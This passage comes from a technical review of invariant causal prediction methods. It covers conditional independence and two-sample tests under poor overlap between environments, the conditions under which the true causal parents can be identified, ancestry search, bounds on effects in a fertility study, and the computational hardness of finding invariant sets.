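| GCM | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Richer regression, no groups | 6.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 100 | 86 |
| Richer regression, groups with similar predictors | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 100 | 28 |
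| The same, with a linear correction within groups | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 100 | 16 |

Patel's preferred design is in the fourth row. Its rates of 6.7 and 6.0 percent are compatible with a true rate of 5 percent, since the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 150 data sets. The rate of 8.7 percent is about two standard errors above 5 percent.

This design handles poor overlap by shuffling environment labels only within groups, so a group from a single environment cannot contribute to a rejection. The test therefore has little power where the environments hardly overlap, which explains much of the fall in power to 28 percent.

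That loss matters less than it seems, because accepting a set that contains the parents and an effect of Y can add a false cause only if the test rejects the set of parents alone. The number of reported causes depends on whether the test rejects sets that leave out a parent, and in this study it always did.

Patel's version of the GCM used ridge regression to predict both functions of Y and the environment indicators, and calculated the residuals by cross-fitting. Patel attributes the test's false rejections to poor overlap, but reducing the ridge penalty from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowered their rate from 100 to 13 percent. The penalty does not affect the overlap, so most of the false rejections must have occurred because too large a penalty caused regression errors, which the poor overlap then magnified.

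This is consistent with Shah and Peters's theorem, because a penalty that flattens both regressions violates the theorem's condition on the product of their errors, however much the environments overlap. The study is good evidence against using the GCM with a carelessly chosen penalty, but weak evidence against using it with well-tuned regressions. Even so, a rate of 13 percent is too high, and a researcher with real data could not have used the false rejection rate to tell which penalty was better.

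### Weighting one environment to resemble the other

Statisticians have studied the same comparison as conditional two-sample testing. They test whether Y has the same distribution given X in two samples whose distributions of X differ. This question arises, for example, before someone applies a prediction model to a new population.

One answer is to treat the sample label as E and run a conditional independence test. Lee and colleagues developed their conversion for this purpose, because the sample sizes are usually fixed in advance. They also show that some tests do not need it. If the regressions are known, the GCM behaves the same in large samples whether the group sizes are fixed or random, so there is no need to leave out data. A test that multiplies the residualised environment by Y instead of the residual of Y can have the wrong level without the conversion.

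Another answer is to weight the data points. Let f₀ and f₁ be the densities of X_S in the two environments. The density ratio is

r(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x),

which equals p(x) / (1 − p(x)) if the environments are equally large. Weighting each data point from environment 0 by r(x) gives that environment the predictor distribution of environment 1. If S is invariant, the weighted data also have the same joint distribution of X_S and Y as environment 1, and an ordinary two-sample test can compare them. Lee and colleagues do this with a classifier, which should not be able to tell the samples apart, and with kernel mean embeddings.

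These tests need an accurate estimate of the density ratio but no regression for Y. For the classifier version, the mean squared error of the estimated ratio must shrink faster than 1/n, which even a correct parametric model does not normally achieve. For the kernel version, it only has to shrink faster than 1/√n. Lee and colleagues use 80 percent of the data to estimate the ratio, which leaves only 20 percent for the test itself.

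Both the classifier and kernel versions assume that any predictor values that can occur in one environment can also occur in the other. They also assume a limit on the average of a power of the density ratio. A power slightly above 2 is enough for the classifier version, while the kernel version needs the fourth power. For two normal distributions with the same variance, these averages are finite at any distance but grow very quickly as the distributions move apart, so the practical problem is the size of the weights. A weighted sample is equivalent to a smaller unweighted one, whose size is roughly the original size divided by the average squared weight. For normal predictors with variance 1 and means a distance d apart, the average squared weight is exp(d²). A weighted sample of 1,000 is therefore equivalent to 368 unweighted data points when d = 1 and 18 when d = 2. When d = 4, the average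 squared weight is about nine million, and no realistic sample is large enough.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods rank a new data point among earlier ones. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) builds on a conformal test by Hu and Lei. The test gives each patient a score based on dose and drop in blood pressure. The p-value for a patient at hospital B is the share of patients at hospital A with a lower score, after weighting them by the density ratio. These p-values average one half over the patients at hospital B if {dose} is invariant, and a good score pushes the average below one half if it is not.

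The best score is the ratio of the two conditional densities of Y, which is hard to estimate. A poor estimate reduces power but does not affect the type I error. Errors in the weights do affect the type I error, because they bias the average directly. Chen and Lei therefore add a correction based on regressing the score comparisons on the predictors. The remaining bias is the average product of the errors in the weights and in this regression, much like the bias of the GCM.

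In simulations with 500 predictors, four of which differed between the samples, the uncorrected test falsely rejected in 61 percent of data sets with the smallest samples and in 25 percent with the largest. The correction reduced these rates to 15 and 7.6 percent. With five predictors, both versions kept the type I error near or below 5 percent. However, Chen and Lei had first removed every data point with a true density ratio below 1/50 or above 50, and the true ratio is unknown in a real study.

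Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, avoid estimating the density ratio. They use a kernel to give more weight to data points with predictors close to those of the new one. The bound on how far the type I error can exceed the chosen level depends on how much the density ratio changes within the kernel's width, so poor overlap is again a problem. If the means of a normal predictor with variance 1 differ by two units between two environments, the ratio changes by a factor of 2.7 over half a unit. A narrower kernel reduces the error but leaves fewer data points for the comparison.

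Lee and colleagues compared tests of all these kinds except the localised one. They used ten predictors, four of which had means one unit apart, so d was 2. In a second version, they cut off every predictor at −0.5 and 0.5, which limits the density ratio and improves the overlap. The violation was a constant difference of 0.5 in the mean of Y. These are the rejection rates in percent for a sample size of 2,000:

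| Test | False rejections, poor overlap | Power, poor overlap | False rejections, better overlap | Power, better overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCM with random forests | 4 | 70 | 6 | 93 |
| PCM with random forests | 0 | 12 | 4 | 100 |
| Weighted classifier | 2 | 9 | 6 | 99 |
| Weighted kernel test | 7 | 9 | 6 | 100 |
| Conformal test | 3 | 69 | 6 | 100 |
| Conformal test with correction | 6 | 67 | 4 | 99 |

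The weighted classifier and kernel test lost almost all their power, as the effective sample size calculation suggests. The GCM kept its level with poor overlap at every sample size from 200 to 2,000, even though the noise had infinite variance, so an unbounded density ratio alone does not make it fail. Patel's environments were probably further apart, and the regressions were different.

The ranking of the tests depends on the violation. The GCM and the conformal tests lost their advantage in a scenario with very noisy outcomes, where both the variance and one slope changed. The method for estimating the ratio also matters. On superconductor data with 81 predictors, several weighted tests falsely rejected too often with linear logistic regression and did considerably better with its kernel version.

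### Generating outcomes and matching flows

A researcher can also learn the whole distribution of Y given X_S instead of weighting the data. In *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a generative model on each sample, use it to generate outcomes at the other sample's predictor values, and compare these with the observed outcomes. Each model's average error has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This approach needs no density ratio, but a model trained at hospital A must predict outcomes for doses that hospital A rarely prescribes. When overlap is poor, the result therefore depends on how well the model extrapolates.

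Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, use flow matching, a technique for training generative models, without generating any outcomes. Draw a random starting point Z₀ from a normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, and let

Z_t = (1 − t) · Z₀ + t · Y.

The point moves in a straight line from Z₀ to Y, with velocity Y − Z₀. The average velocity at position z, time t and predictors x is

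v(t, z, x) = mean of Y − Z₀ given Z_t = z and X_S = x.

At t = 0, the velocity is the mean of Y at x, minus z. At later times, it also depends on the variance and shape of Y's distribution at x. Under regularity conditions, two environments have the same velocities exactly when Y has the same distribution given X_S in both. An ordinary regression can therefore reveal any difference between these conditional distributions.

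The test then works much like the GCM. One neural network predicts the velocity from t, z and x in the pooled data, and another predicts the environment from the same inputs. The product of their residuals has the conditional mean

π · (1 − π) · (v₁ − v₀),

where π is the probability of environment 1 given the inputs. A kernel keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling. The test needs no bootstrap, and as with the GCM, the product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n. But the factor π · (1 − π) also means that the signal still fades when the environments separate.

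Zhu and Zhao tested this with 2,000 data points per environment and 500 repetitions. In one experiment, the standard deviation of Y doubled in the second environment while its mean stayed the same at every x. Each predictor's mean differed by 0.4 between the environments, so d was 0.9 with 5 predictors and 4 with 100. The best guess of the environment from the predictors would be right about 67 percent of the time with 5 predictors and 98 percent with 100. The table gives rejection rates in percent.

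| Test | False rejections, 5 predictors | Power, 5 predictors | False rejections, 100 predictors | Power, 100 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 5 | 100 | 6 | 58 |
| Generated outcomes, diffusion model | 4 | 55 | 7 | 51 |
| Generated outcomes, mixture density network | 4 | 31 | 3 | 27 |
| Conformal test with logistic regression | 5 | 6 | 47 | 48 |

With 100 predictors, the conformal test rejected almost half of the true null hypotheses, nearly the same rate at which it rejected false ones. The large number of predictors is probably not the main reason. In another experiment, where d stayed at 2 as the number of predictors rose from 5 to 100, the conformal test's false rejection rate fell from 5 to 3 percent. The flow-matching test's power against a small difference in means fell only from 65 to 62 percent.

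The tests with generated outcomes performed well despite the poor overlap, but the simulated relation was linear, which makes extrapolation fairly easy. With three outcomes instead of one, the diffusion version detected the doubled standard deviation every time, while the flow-matching version detected it 57 percent of the time.

### Testing only where the environments overlap

A researcher can also remove data points where one environment is very unlikely, as Chen and Lei did in their simulation with five predictors. When the environments are equally large, Chen and Lei's limits of 1/50 and 50 keep the points where each environment has a probability of at least about 2 percent. In practice, researchers have to estimate these probabilities.

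Selecting data points by their values of X_S does not invalidate a test of the true parents, because if Y is independent of E given X_S, it remains so among the selected points. Estimating the probabilities from the same data is also harmless, as long as the estimates do not use Y.

However, the selection must use only the variables in the candidate set. Suppose hospital B books two extra visits for every patient, and a researcher keeps only patients with four to six visits at either hospital. At hospital B, these are patients who would have had two to four visits elsewhere. Because doctors look at blood pressure when they schedule visits, patients on the same dose now have different blood pressure at the two hospitals, and a test may reject {dose}. Each candidate set therefore needs its own selection of data points. If hardly any remain for a set, the test will usually accept it, which preserves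 the coverage guarantee but can prevent the procedure from identifying any causes.

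## What do the accepted sets say about the causes?

With unlimited data, complete overlap and a perfect test, invariant causal prediction would accept exactly the invariant sets, and there are usually many of these. In the drug study, dose is a parent of blood pressure, and eye colour is neither a cause nor an effect of it. Among patients on the same dose, eye colour carries no information about blood pressure at any hospital, so {dose} and {dose, eye colour} are both invariant.

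The same holds for every predictor that the target Y does not affect. The noise in Y is independent of such a predictor, so once the parents are known, adding it changes nothing. Patel concludes that invariance alone can never single out the parents. If ten of the measured predictors are neither parents nor descendants of Y, 1,024 invariant sets contain all the parents and no descendant.

### Two conditions on the environments

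Patel gives a complete list of the invariant sets under two conditions, in addition to the assumption that no environment intervenes on Y:

- Parent activation: for every set that lacks a parent, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments.
- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, this distribution also differs between at least two environments.

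A set S is then invariant exactly when

PA ⊆ S and S contains no descendant of Y.

The parents are therefore the unique smallest invariant set and the intersection of all invariant sets. Patel states this result under both parent and descendant activation, but parent activation is enough, since it rules out every set that lacks a parent. Descendant activation only rules out some of the larger sets.

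A researcher cannot find the parents by testing one variable at a time. If blood pressure depends on dose and age, and the hospitals differ in both, then {dose, age} is invariant but neither {dose} nor {age} is.

Patel checked these predictions on eight random models, each with eight predictors, three of which were parents. The test accepted the true parents every time. It also accepted 92 to 100 percent of the sets that added one harmless predictor to the parents. However, the parents were the smallest accepted set in only three of the eight models with 500 data points, six with 1,000 and seven with 2,000. For the parents to be the smallest accepted set, the test must reject every smaller set, which is much harder than rejecting most of them.

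### When the environments do not reveal an effect or a cause

The first section's example of a false cause violates descendant activation, because the environments left the equation for X₂, an effect of Y, unchanged. The intersection is still correct if the test is perfect, but a researcher who picks the accepted set with the best predictions would choose {X₁, X₂} instead of the true parent set {X₁}. If the environments had also changed the equation for X₂, a powerful test would have rejected {X₁, X₂}, and wrongly rejecting {X₁} would have led the method to report no causes instead of a false one.

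Violations of parent activation are more common, and they make the procedure miss true causes. Suppose blood pressure depends on dose and age. Hospital B prescribes higher doses than hospital A, but both treat the same mix of ages, and doctors ignore age when they choose a dose. Patients on a given dose then have the same mix of ages at both hospitals, so {dose} is invariant and the procedure misses age.

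If the doctors give older patients higher doses, patients on 10 milligrams are younger at hospital B, where doses are generally higher, than at hospital A. Blood pressure at a given dose therefore differs between the hospitals, and only {dose, age} is invariant. The procedure finds both causes, even though the hospitals still do not affect anyone's age.

Mogensen, Thams and Peters (2022), in *Invariant Ancestry Search*, give a general formula for what a perfect test would find:

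PA(Y) ∩ (CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))).

Here CH(E) is the set of variables that the environment changes directly, and AN(Y) is the set of ancestors of Y. The procedure finds a parent of Y if the environment changes it directly, or if it is a direct cause of another ancestor that the environment changes directly. Age meets the second condition once doctors take it into account. The formula assumes no hidden variables and a faithful distribution, in which every independence follows from the causal graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel.

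The procedure can miss a parent even when the environments shift its distribution. Suppose the dose of a drug affects its concentration in the blood, and only the concentration directly affects blood pressure. If the hospitals shift the concentration only through the dose, then {dose} and {concentration} are both invariant. These sets share no variable, so the procedure reports no causes, however different the hospitals are.

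Cancellation can hide causes even when the environments intervene on each of them. Peters and colleagues give this example, where the three noise terms are independent and ε₁ and ε₂ have the same distribution:

- X₁ = ε₁
- X₂ = −X₁ + ε₂
- Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε_Y

X₁ + X₂ equals ε₂ both without an intervention and in a second environment that sets X₁ to 0. In a third environment that sets X₂ to 0, the sum is ε₁. Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set is invariant. The example depends on fixing each variable at exactly its usual mean. For linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that fixing each predictor in turn at any value other than its usual mean identifies all the parents.

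A nonlinear relation can hide a cause without such a coincidence. Let every milligram of the drug and every weekly hour of exercise lower blood pressure by one point, up to a ceiling of 10 points:

Y = min(dose + exercise, 10) + noise.

Hospital A prescribes between 0 and 20 milligrams, and hospital B between 10 and 20. Patients at hospital B exercise more. At doses of 10 milligrams or more, every patient has reached the ceiling, so exercise makes no difference. Exercise matters at lower doses, but only hospital A prescribes them. The set {dose} is therefore invariant wherever the two hospitals can be compared, and the procedure misses exercise even though it differs between them. A third hospital with low doses and different exercise habits from hospital A would allow the procedure to detect its effect.

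Patel describes the same problem for a function that levels off,

tanh(z) + 0.5·sin(2z),

where z is a weighted sum of the parents. A large shift in one parent can move z to where tanh is almost flat, and shifts in the other parents then hardly reach Y. Since tanh never becomes completely flat, an enormous sample could in principle still reveal them. A researcher with real data cannot check whether this is happening, because that would require knowing the parents and the function.

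### Hidden common causes

In the study where the dose acts through the concentration, unrecorded kidney disease could raise both the drug's concentration and blood pressure. Among patients with the same concentration, those on a low dose would then be more likely to have kidney disease, since something other than the dose must have raised their concentration. The hospital that prescribes lower doses would therefore have more patients with kidney disease at any given concentration, so the set {concentration} would no longer be invariant, even though concentration is the only measured parent of blood pressure.

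{dose} is still invariant, because kidney disease is equally common at every dose. {dose, concentration} is also invariant. The procedure reports the dose, which is only an indirect cause of blood pressure.

When hidden common causes make the method fail, it generally does so by returning indirect causes of Y. Peters and colleagues prove that, if the distribution is faithful, the intersection of all invariant sets contains only ancestors of Y, even with hidden variables. If an invariant set contains variables that are not ancestors of Y, at least one of them does not affect any other variable in the set. Removing that variable keeps the set invariant, because conditioning on it can create a link between Y and the environment E but can't block one. Repeating this leaves an invariant set that contains only ancestors, so the intersection can contain only ancestors too.

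The argument also holds in finite samples, as long as some invariant set exists and the test is valid for it. There may be no invariant set if the environments change a hidden parent of Y, as in the simulations by Kook and colleagues that produced false causes in small samples.

For linear effects, Peters and colleagues suggest a different test that allows hidden common causes. It assumes

Y = γ·X + g(H, ε),

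where H are the hidden variables and g can be any function. In the example, g contains the effect of kidney disease, which is equally common at both hospitals. With the true γ, the difference Y − γ·X therefore has the same distribution in every environment. A regression cannot find this γ, because H affects both X and Y, so the researcher has to try many values of γ and accept the set if any of them works. The coverage guarantee for parents then holds again. But the search takes exponentially longer with each additional predictor, and the test does not always identify the parents. If the concentration is proportional to the dose plus the effect of kidney disease and noise, the test accepts {dose} as well as {concentration}, and the procedure reports nothing.

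### Searching for ancestors

Hidden variables can turn the result into a list of ancestors anyway, so it makes sense to look for ancestors from the start. Mogensen and colleagues do this with invariant ancestry search, which changes the last step of the procedure. They call a set minimally invariant if it is invariant but none of its proper subsets is. Their method reports the union of all minimally invariant sets instead of the intersection of all invariant sets.

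With a perfect test and a faithful distribution, every variable in this union is an ancestor of Y, even if there are hidden variables. If there are none, the union also contains the intersection and is itself invariant, so researchers can use it to make predictions in new environments.

The table compares the two methods in the examples so far, assuming perfect tests.

| Study | Measured parents | Minimally invariant sets | Intersection reports | Union reports |
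|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors ignore age | dose, age | {dose} | dose | dose |
| Doctors consider age | dose, age | {dose, age} | dose, age | dose, age |
| Ceiling on the effect | dose, exercise | {dose} | dose | dose |
| Dose acts through concentration | concentration | {dose}, {concentration} | nothing | dose, concentration |
| The same, with hidden kidney disease | concentration | {dose} | dose | dose |

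The union is more useful in the fourth study, but it needs a much better test. If a weak test wrongly accepts {visits}, which is an effect of blood pressure, the intersection can only lose variables, but the union gains a false cause. The guarantee of Mogensen and colleagues therefore holds only in large samples, and only if the test detects every violation in the sets that contain no minimally invariant set. Unlike the intersection, the union also requires a correction for the number of tests. Mogensen and colleagues also test the empty set at a very strict level, because if the environments barely affect Y, the test will probably miss other violations too, and it is then safer to report nothing.

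Mogensen and colleagues searched the yeast data for single genes that form minimally invariant sets, using a linear test. They tested the empty set at a level of 10⁻¹² and dropped the 3,631 of 6,170 target genes for which the test did not reject it. Of the 23 cause-effect pairs they found and could check, seven were correct. The original method had got six of eight pairs right by the same standard, so the union found one more correct pair but 14 more incorrect ones. At levels of 10⁻¹⁵ or below, more than 80 percent of the pairs from the ancestry search were correct, but the search found at most five.

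Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that under stronger assumptions, a baseline environment and two others can be enough to identify the whole causal graph, not just the ancestors of one variable. The result holds for any number of variables and for nonlinear relations, but it requires normal noise, invertible relations and no hidden common causes. The environments may change only the size of the noise, and with just two extra environments, each must change it for every variable. That includes the noise in Y, which invariant causal prediction requires to stay the same. A researcher therefore has to know which variables the environments affect before choosing between the two approaches.

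### The smallest accepted set or the intersection

If the parents are the smallest invariant set, a researcher could also report the smallest accepted set. Patel compared this minimal rule with the usual intersection rule in the earlier experiment with 1,000 predictors, four parents and five environments. The environments shifted all the parents and direct effects of Y, so both activation conditions were meant to hold.

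A preliminary step selected ten predictors, and the kernel-based test then checked every subset of up to four of them. The minimal rule chose the smallest accepted set, breaking ties in size by the best cross-validated predictions. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity to the true parents over eight data sets per sample size.

| Method | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | False causes per data set, n = 2,000 |
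|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal rule | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Intersection rule | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Linear invariant causal prediction | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Preliminary selection, best four | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Lasso on pooled data | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 6.00 |

The lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, reported ten variables, including all four parents. The preliminary selection alone came closer to the true set than any method that tested invariance, at least with 500 or more data points. But about a quarter of the variables it reported were false, and nothing limits that share. Testing for invariance is worthwhile only if avoiding false causes matters more than overlap with the true set.

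A wrongly accepted set affects the two rules differently. Under the minimal rule, a small set that passes by mistake replaces the whole answer. Ten predictors have 175 non-empty subsets with fewer than four variables, and the test has to reject all of them. If it wrongly accepted each one with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others, at least one would pass in 83 percent of data sets. Under the intersection rule, the same mistake removes parents from the report but cannot add anything to it.

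The accepted sets in the experiment show both effects. With 500 data points, the test accepted on average 0.8 of the ten single variables and 25 of the 210 four-variable sets. The minimal rule therefore often stopped at a single variable, and the intersection was always empty or wrong. With 2,000 data points, the test accepted no single variables and only four of the four-variable sets.

Wrongly rejecting the parents can harm both rules. Patel attributes the intersection rule's 0.38 false causes per data set with 1,000 data points to such rejections. The preliminary selection may also have contributed, since it kept only 81 percent of the parents on average at that sample size.

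The clean result with 2,000 data points also did not hold for other numbers of predictors. At that sample size, the intersection rule returned five false causes across eight data sets with 200 predictors, and three across eight with 2,000. Linear invariant causal prediction returned none in either case. It found exactly the four parents in five of eight data sets with 200 predictors, four with 1,000 and three with 2,000, and returned nothing in the rest. The kernel version returned more false causes overall and found exactly the four parents less often, so its flexibility did not help with relations that always increase.

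Limiting each set to four variables made the task easier because Y has four parents. A lower limit would have excluded the true set, while a higher one would have added many invariant sets that contain the parents, and many more that contain effects of Y.

Patel also varied how strongly the environments affected the parents, again with 1,000 predictors and 2,000 data points:

| Environments that shift each parent | Minimal rule | Intersection rule |
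|---|---|---|
| every one except the baseline | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| one | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| none | 0.27 | 0.03 |

When no environment shifted the parents directly, the intersection rule returned almost no variables, with at most 0.12 false causes per data set. This is the right result, since the data no longer identify the parents, but the minimal rule still returned variables. Patel therefore considers the intersection rule more defensible when nobody knows how clearly the environments separate the invariant sets from the others, as is usually the case.

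### What an empty intersection can still reveal

The data can contain information about the causes even when the accepted sets have an empty intersection. Heinze-Deml and colleagues show this in a study of fertility, measured as the average number of children per woman. They used United Nations data on countries over several decades, with six continents as environments, counting North and South America separately. The nine possible causes were infant mortality, mortality under the age of five, income per head and its growth, education spending, girls' primary education, exports, imports, and the share of people living in cities.

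They used the conditional quantile test at a level of 10 percent, and it accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and income per head

No variable is in all three accepted sets, so the procedure identifies no causes. This is mainly because infant mortality and under-five mortality are highly correlated and either can replace the other.

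Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore introduce defining sets, an idea from multiple testing. A defining set contains at least one variable from every accepted set, and no smaller set within it does. If the test accepts the set of true parents, which happens with probability at least 90 percent here, every defining set contains at least one parent.

In this study, the first accepted set contains only under-five mortality, so every defining set must include it. Each must also include at least one variable from each of the other two accepted sets. Infant mortality is in both, so adding it is enough. Without it, a defining set needs imports or urban population from the second set, and education spending, exports or income per head from the third, which gives six combinations. There are therefore seven defining sets, and the smallest is {infant mortality, under-five mortality}. If the assumptions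 hold, at least one of these two variables is a parent of fertility, but the data do not show which.

The small number of accepted sets is somewhat suspicious. If under-five mortality were the only parent, adding any predictor that fertility does not affect should give another invariant set. The nine predictors have 512 subsets, and 256 of them contain under-five mortality, but only one of those 256 was accepted. Fertility may affect several of the other predictors, or the test may reject larger sets too easily. Fisher's exact test assumes independent data points, but figures for the same country in successive years are far from independent.

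### Bounds on the size of an effect

The accepted sets also limit how large an effect can be. For each accepted set S, a researcher can calculate a confidence band, which is a range of regression functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. Since any accepted set might be the parents, Heinze-Deml and colleagues combine the bands of all of them:

F̂ = union of F̂_S over all accepted sets S.

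This union contains the true causal function with probability at least 1 − 2α. It can miss the function only if the test rejects the parents or the band for the parents does not contain the function, and each of these errors has probability at most α.

The average causal effect of changing the predictors from x to x′ is the mean of Y when an intervention sets them to x′ minus the mean when it sets them to x. Each function g in the union implies an effect of g(x′) − g(x), and the bounds are the lowest and highest of these effects. For example, if one accepted set allows effects between −0.4 and −0.2 and another between −0.3 and 0, the bounds are −0.4 and 0.

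For Nigeria in 1993, changing infant mortality or under-five mortality alone gave bounds on the change in fertility that included zero, because each variable is missing from one of the accepted sets. When Heinze-Deml and colleagues changed both together, predicted fertility rose with child mortality for all three sets. They also set both rates to the European average for every African country in 2013. For most countries, the whole interval for the predicted change in fertility was below zero. The exceptions were mostly countries where child mortality was already close to the European level.

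A random forest that treated all nine predictors as causes gave narrower intervals. To check whether these were too narrow, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time, fitted the models to the other five, and predicted the change in log fertility from 1973 to 2008 for each country on the omitted continent. A baseline used the average change on the other five continents. The table gives the share of countries whose true change was inside the interval.

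| Promised coverage | Accepted sets | Random forest | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 58% | 32% | 36% |

Only the intervals from the accepted sets reached their stated coverage at every level, partly because they are wide, since a union of several intervals covers more than any one of them. The simple baseline also reached its stated coverage at 95 percent, without any causal model. Countries on the same continent tend to change together, so this is closer to six tests than to one for each country. The comparison is good evidence that the random forest was overconfident on a new continent, but weaker evidence that the accepted sets contain the causes. It only shows that the intervals covered changes that happened without anyone intervening on child mortality.

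Using continent as the environment is the weakest part of the study, because continents also differ in attitudes to family size. Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention these attitudes as a possible missing cause that is hard to measure. If they are one, a perfect test would probably reject every set, so the three sets that passed are reassuring only if the test had enough power to reject them. Causation may also run in both directions, for instance if short gaps between births put infants at risk, and the model does not allow for this.

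A comparison over time instead of between continents provides some support. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a 1995 study of Iran by Adrian Raftery and others. Fertility there began to fall in 1959, after rapid economic growth started in 1955 but before most of the change in ideas about family life, which came in 1967 and later. Raftery's group concluded that falling child mortality accounted for at least a quarter of the decline.

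## Can a model learn the invariant predictors without testing every subset?

Testing every subset of the predictors takes at least one regression per subset. At one second per subset, this takes about nine minutes for the nine predictors in the fertility study, 12 days for 20 predictors and 34 years for 30. Limiting the size of the subsets helps, but can still leave too many to test. In the yeast data, each gene has 6,169 possible causes, which form about 60 trillion subsets of four.

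### Selecting predictors first

The usual way to avoid testing every subset is screening, which means first selecting a few promising predictors. Keeping ten predictors leaves 1,024 subsets to test. Screening also reduces the number of subsets for which the regressions have to be accurate. Patel uses this to show that the sample size needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of predictors.

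But screening may drop a parent, which weakens the coverage guarantee. If screening keeps all the parents with probability 95 percent, and the test accepts them with probability 95 percent, the guarantee falls to 90 percent. Even a method that keeps each of four parents with probability 90 percent, independently of the others, keeps all four only 66 percent of the time.

Screening methods look for good predictors, and the effects of Y often predict it better than its causes. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, give an example with two environments, in which all noise terms are independent:

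- X₁ = ε₁
- Y = X₁ + ε_Y
- X₂ = ⅔·Y + noise in the first environment and ½·Y + noise in the second
- X₃ = ⅔·Y + noise in the first environment and ¼·Y + noise in the second

Every predictor has variance 1. A linear regression on the pooled data gives coefficients of 0.43 for X₁, 0.75 for X₂ and 0.29 for X₃. A screening step that kept only the predictor with the largest coefficient would drop X₁, the only cause of Y.

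Wu and colleagues show how much screening predictors first can hurt accuracy, using simulations with 450 predictors, at most ten of which belonged to the true set. They kept the ten predictors with the largest lasso coefficients. Every method that relied on this step almost never found the exact set, whether there were 2 environments or 40, mainly because screening had already removed some of the true predictors. As the number of environments grew, invariant causal prediction more often rejected every subset of the remaining predictors. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure of coverage, which is harsh because rejecting every subset means reporting no false causes.

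### Why no fast method always works

The lasso finds good predictors quickly, without trying every combination. Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do the same for invariant sets in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

Their problem is simpler than invariant causal prediction. It has two environments, all relations are linear, and the exact covariances are known, as if the sample were unlimited. The question is only whether some set of predictors has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both environments.

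The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into this question. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all the clauses. Each clause has three letters, which have eight combinations of true and false, and seven of these satisfy the clause. The construction has one predictor for each of the seven combinations in every clause, plus one for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with three clauses gives 22 predictors.

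In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1 for any set of predictors. In the second environment, the covariances make every coefficient 1 only if the set contains the extra predictor and exactly one predictor per clause, and no two of these contradict each other. Such a set is a solution to the puzzle. A fast algorithm for finding invariant sets would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and hence every other problem in NP.

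The problem stays hard even if there is at most one such set, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing among many. It also stays hard if each predictor is correlated with only a few others, or if the whole distribution has to be invariant. Approximating the answer is also hard. With d predictors, no fast algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−c), for any fixed c above zero, however much data it has. In sparse regression, by contrast, fast methods such as the lasso may miss the best possible error but still reach a decent one.

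These results apply to the worst case. The covariances in real hospital data are unlikely to encode logic problems, so a fast method can still work if it makes an assumption that excludes such cases.

### A penalty for unstable predictors

Gu and colleagues propose one such assumption for linear models, namely that each predictor in the true set also belongs to a small invariant set. Their method, invariance-guided regularization, tests only sets of up to k predictors. For each predictor j, it looks for the most stable of these sets that contains j. The instability of that set, w(j), is the typical difference between the best linear prediction in one environment and the pooled one. The method then minimises

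½ · (mean squared error) + γ · Σ_j w(j) · |β_j|.

Predictors in a small invariant set have w(j) = 0, so they are not penalized. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary pooled regression. If the assumption holds and every set with a misleading predictor is unstable, the method recovers the true coefficients when γ is large enough.

In the example with three predictors and k = 1, the weights are 0 for X₁, 1/6 for X₂ and 5/12 for X₃. (The paper prints 1/4 for X₃, but its formula gives 5/12.) As γ grows, X₃ drops out at about 0.56 and X₂ at 3.5, which leaves only the cause, X₁. Between those two values of γ, the model still uses X₂, which can help prediction if new environments resemble the old ones.

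The choice of k matters when causes are stable only together, such as dose and age when the hospitals differ in both. In that case, the method penalises both causes if k = 1 and neither if k = 2.

Gu and colleagues used k = 2 to predict the daily returns of two property companies from 199 predictors. The predictors were the other large companies' returns on the same day and all the companies' returns on the day before. With k = 2, the method considers 19,900 sets instead of about 10⁶⁰. They trained the model on two periods of 100 days and measured R², the share of variance explained, in the worst of four later periods. It was 0.13 for one company and 0.05 for the other. The best competing method reached 0.05 and −0.01, where a negative value is worse than always predicting zero. The experiment supports using the method to make predictions more robust, but it cannot show whether the method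 finds causes, because nobody knows the true causes of these returns.

### Training a predictor against opponents

Neural networks can avoid the search over sets. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduce FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularization). They train one network, g, to predict Y. For each environment e, they also train an opponent network, f_e, to predict the residuals of g in that environment, using only the predictors that g uses.

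Let S be the set of predictors that g uses, and r = Y − g(X_S) the residual. Training looks for

min over S and g, max over all f_e, of Σ_e E_e[ r² + γ · ( r · f_e(X_S) − ½ · f_e(X_S)² ) ],

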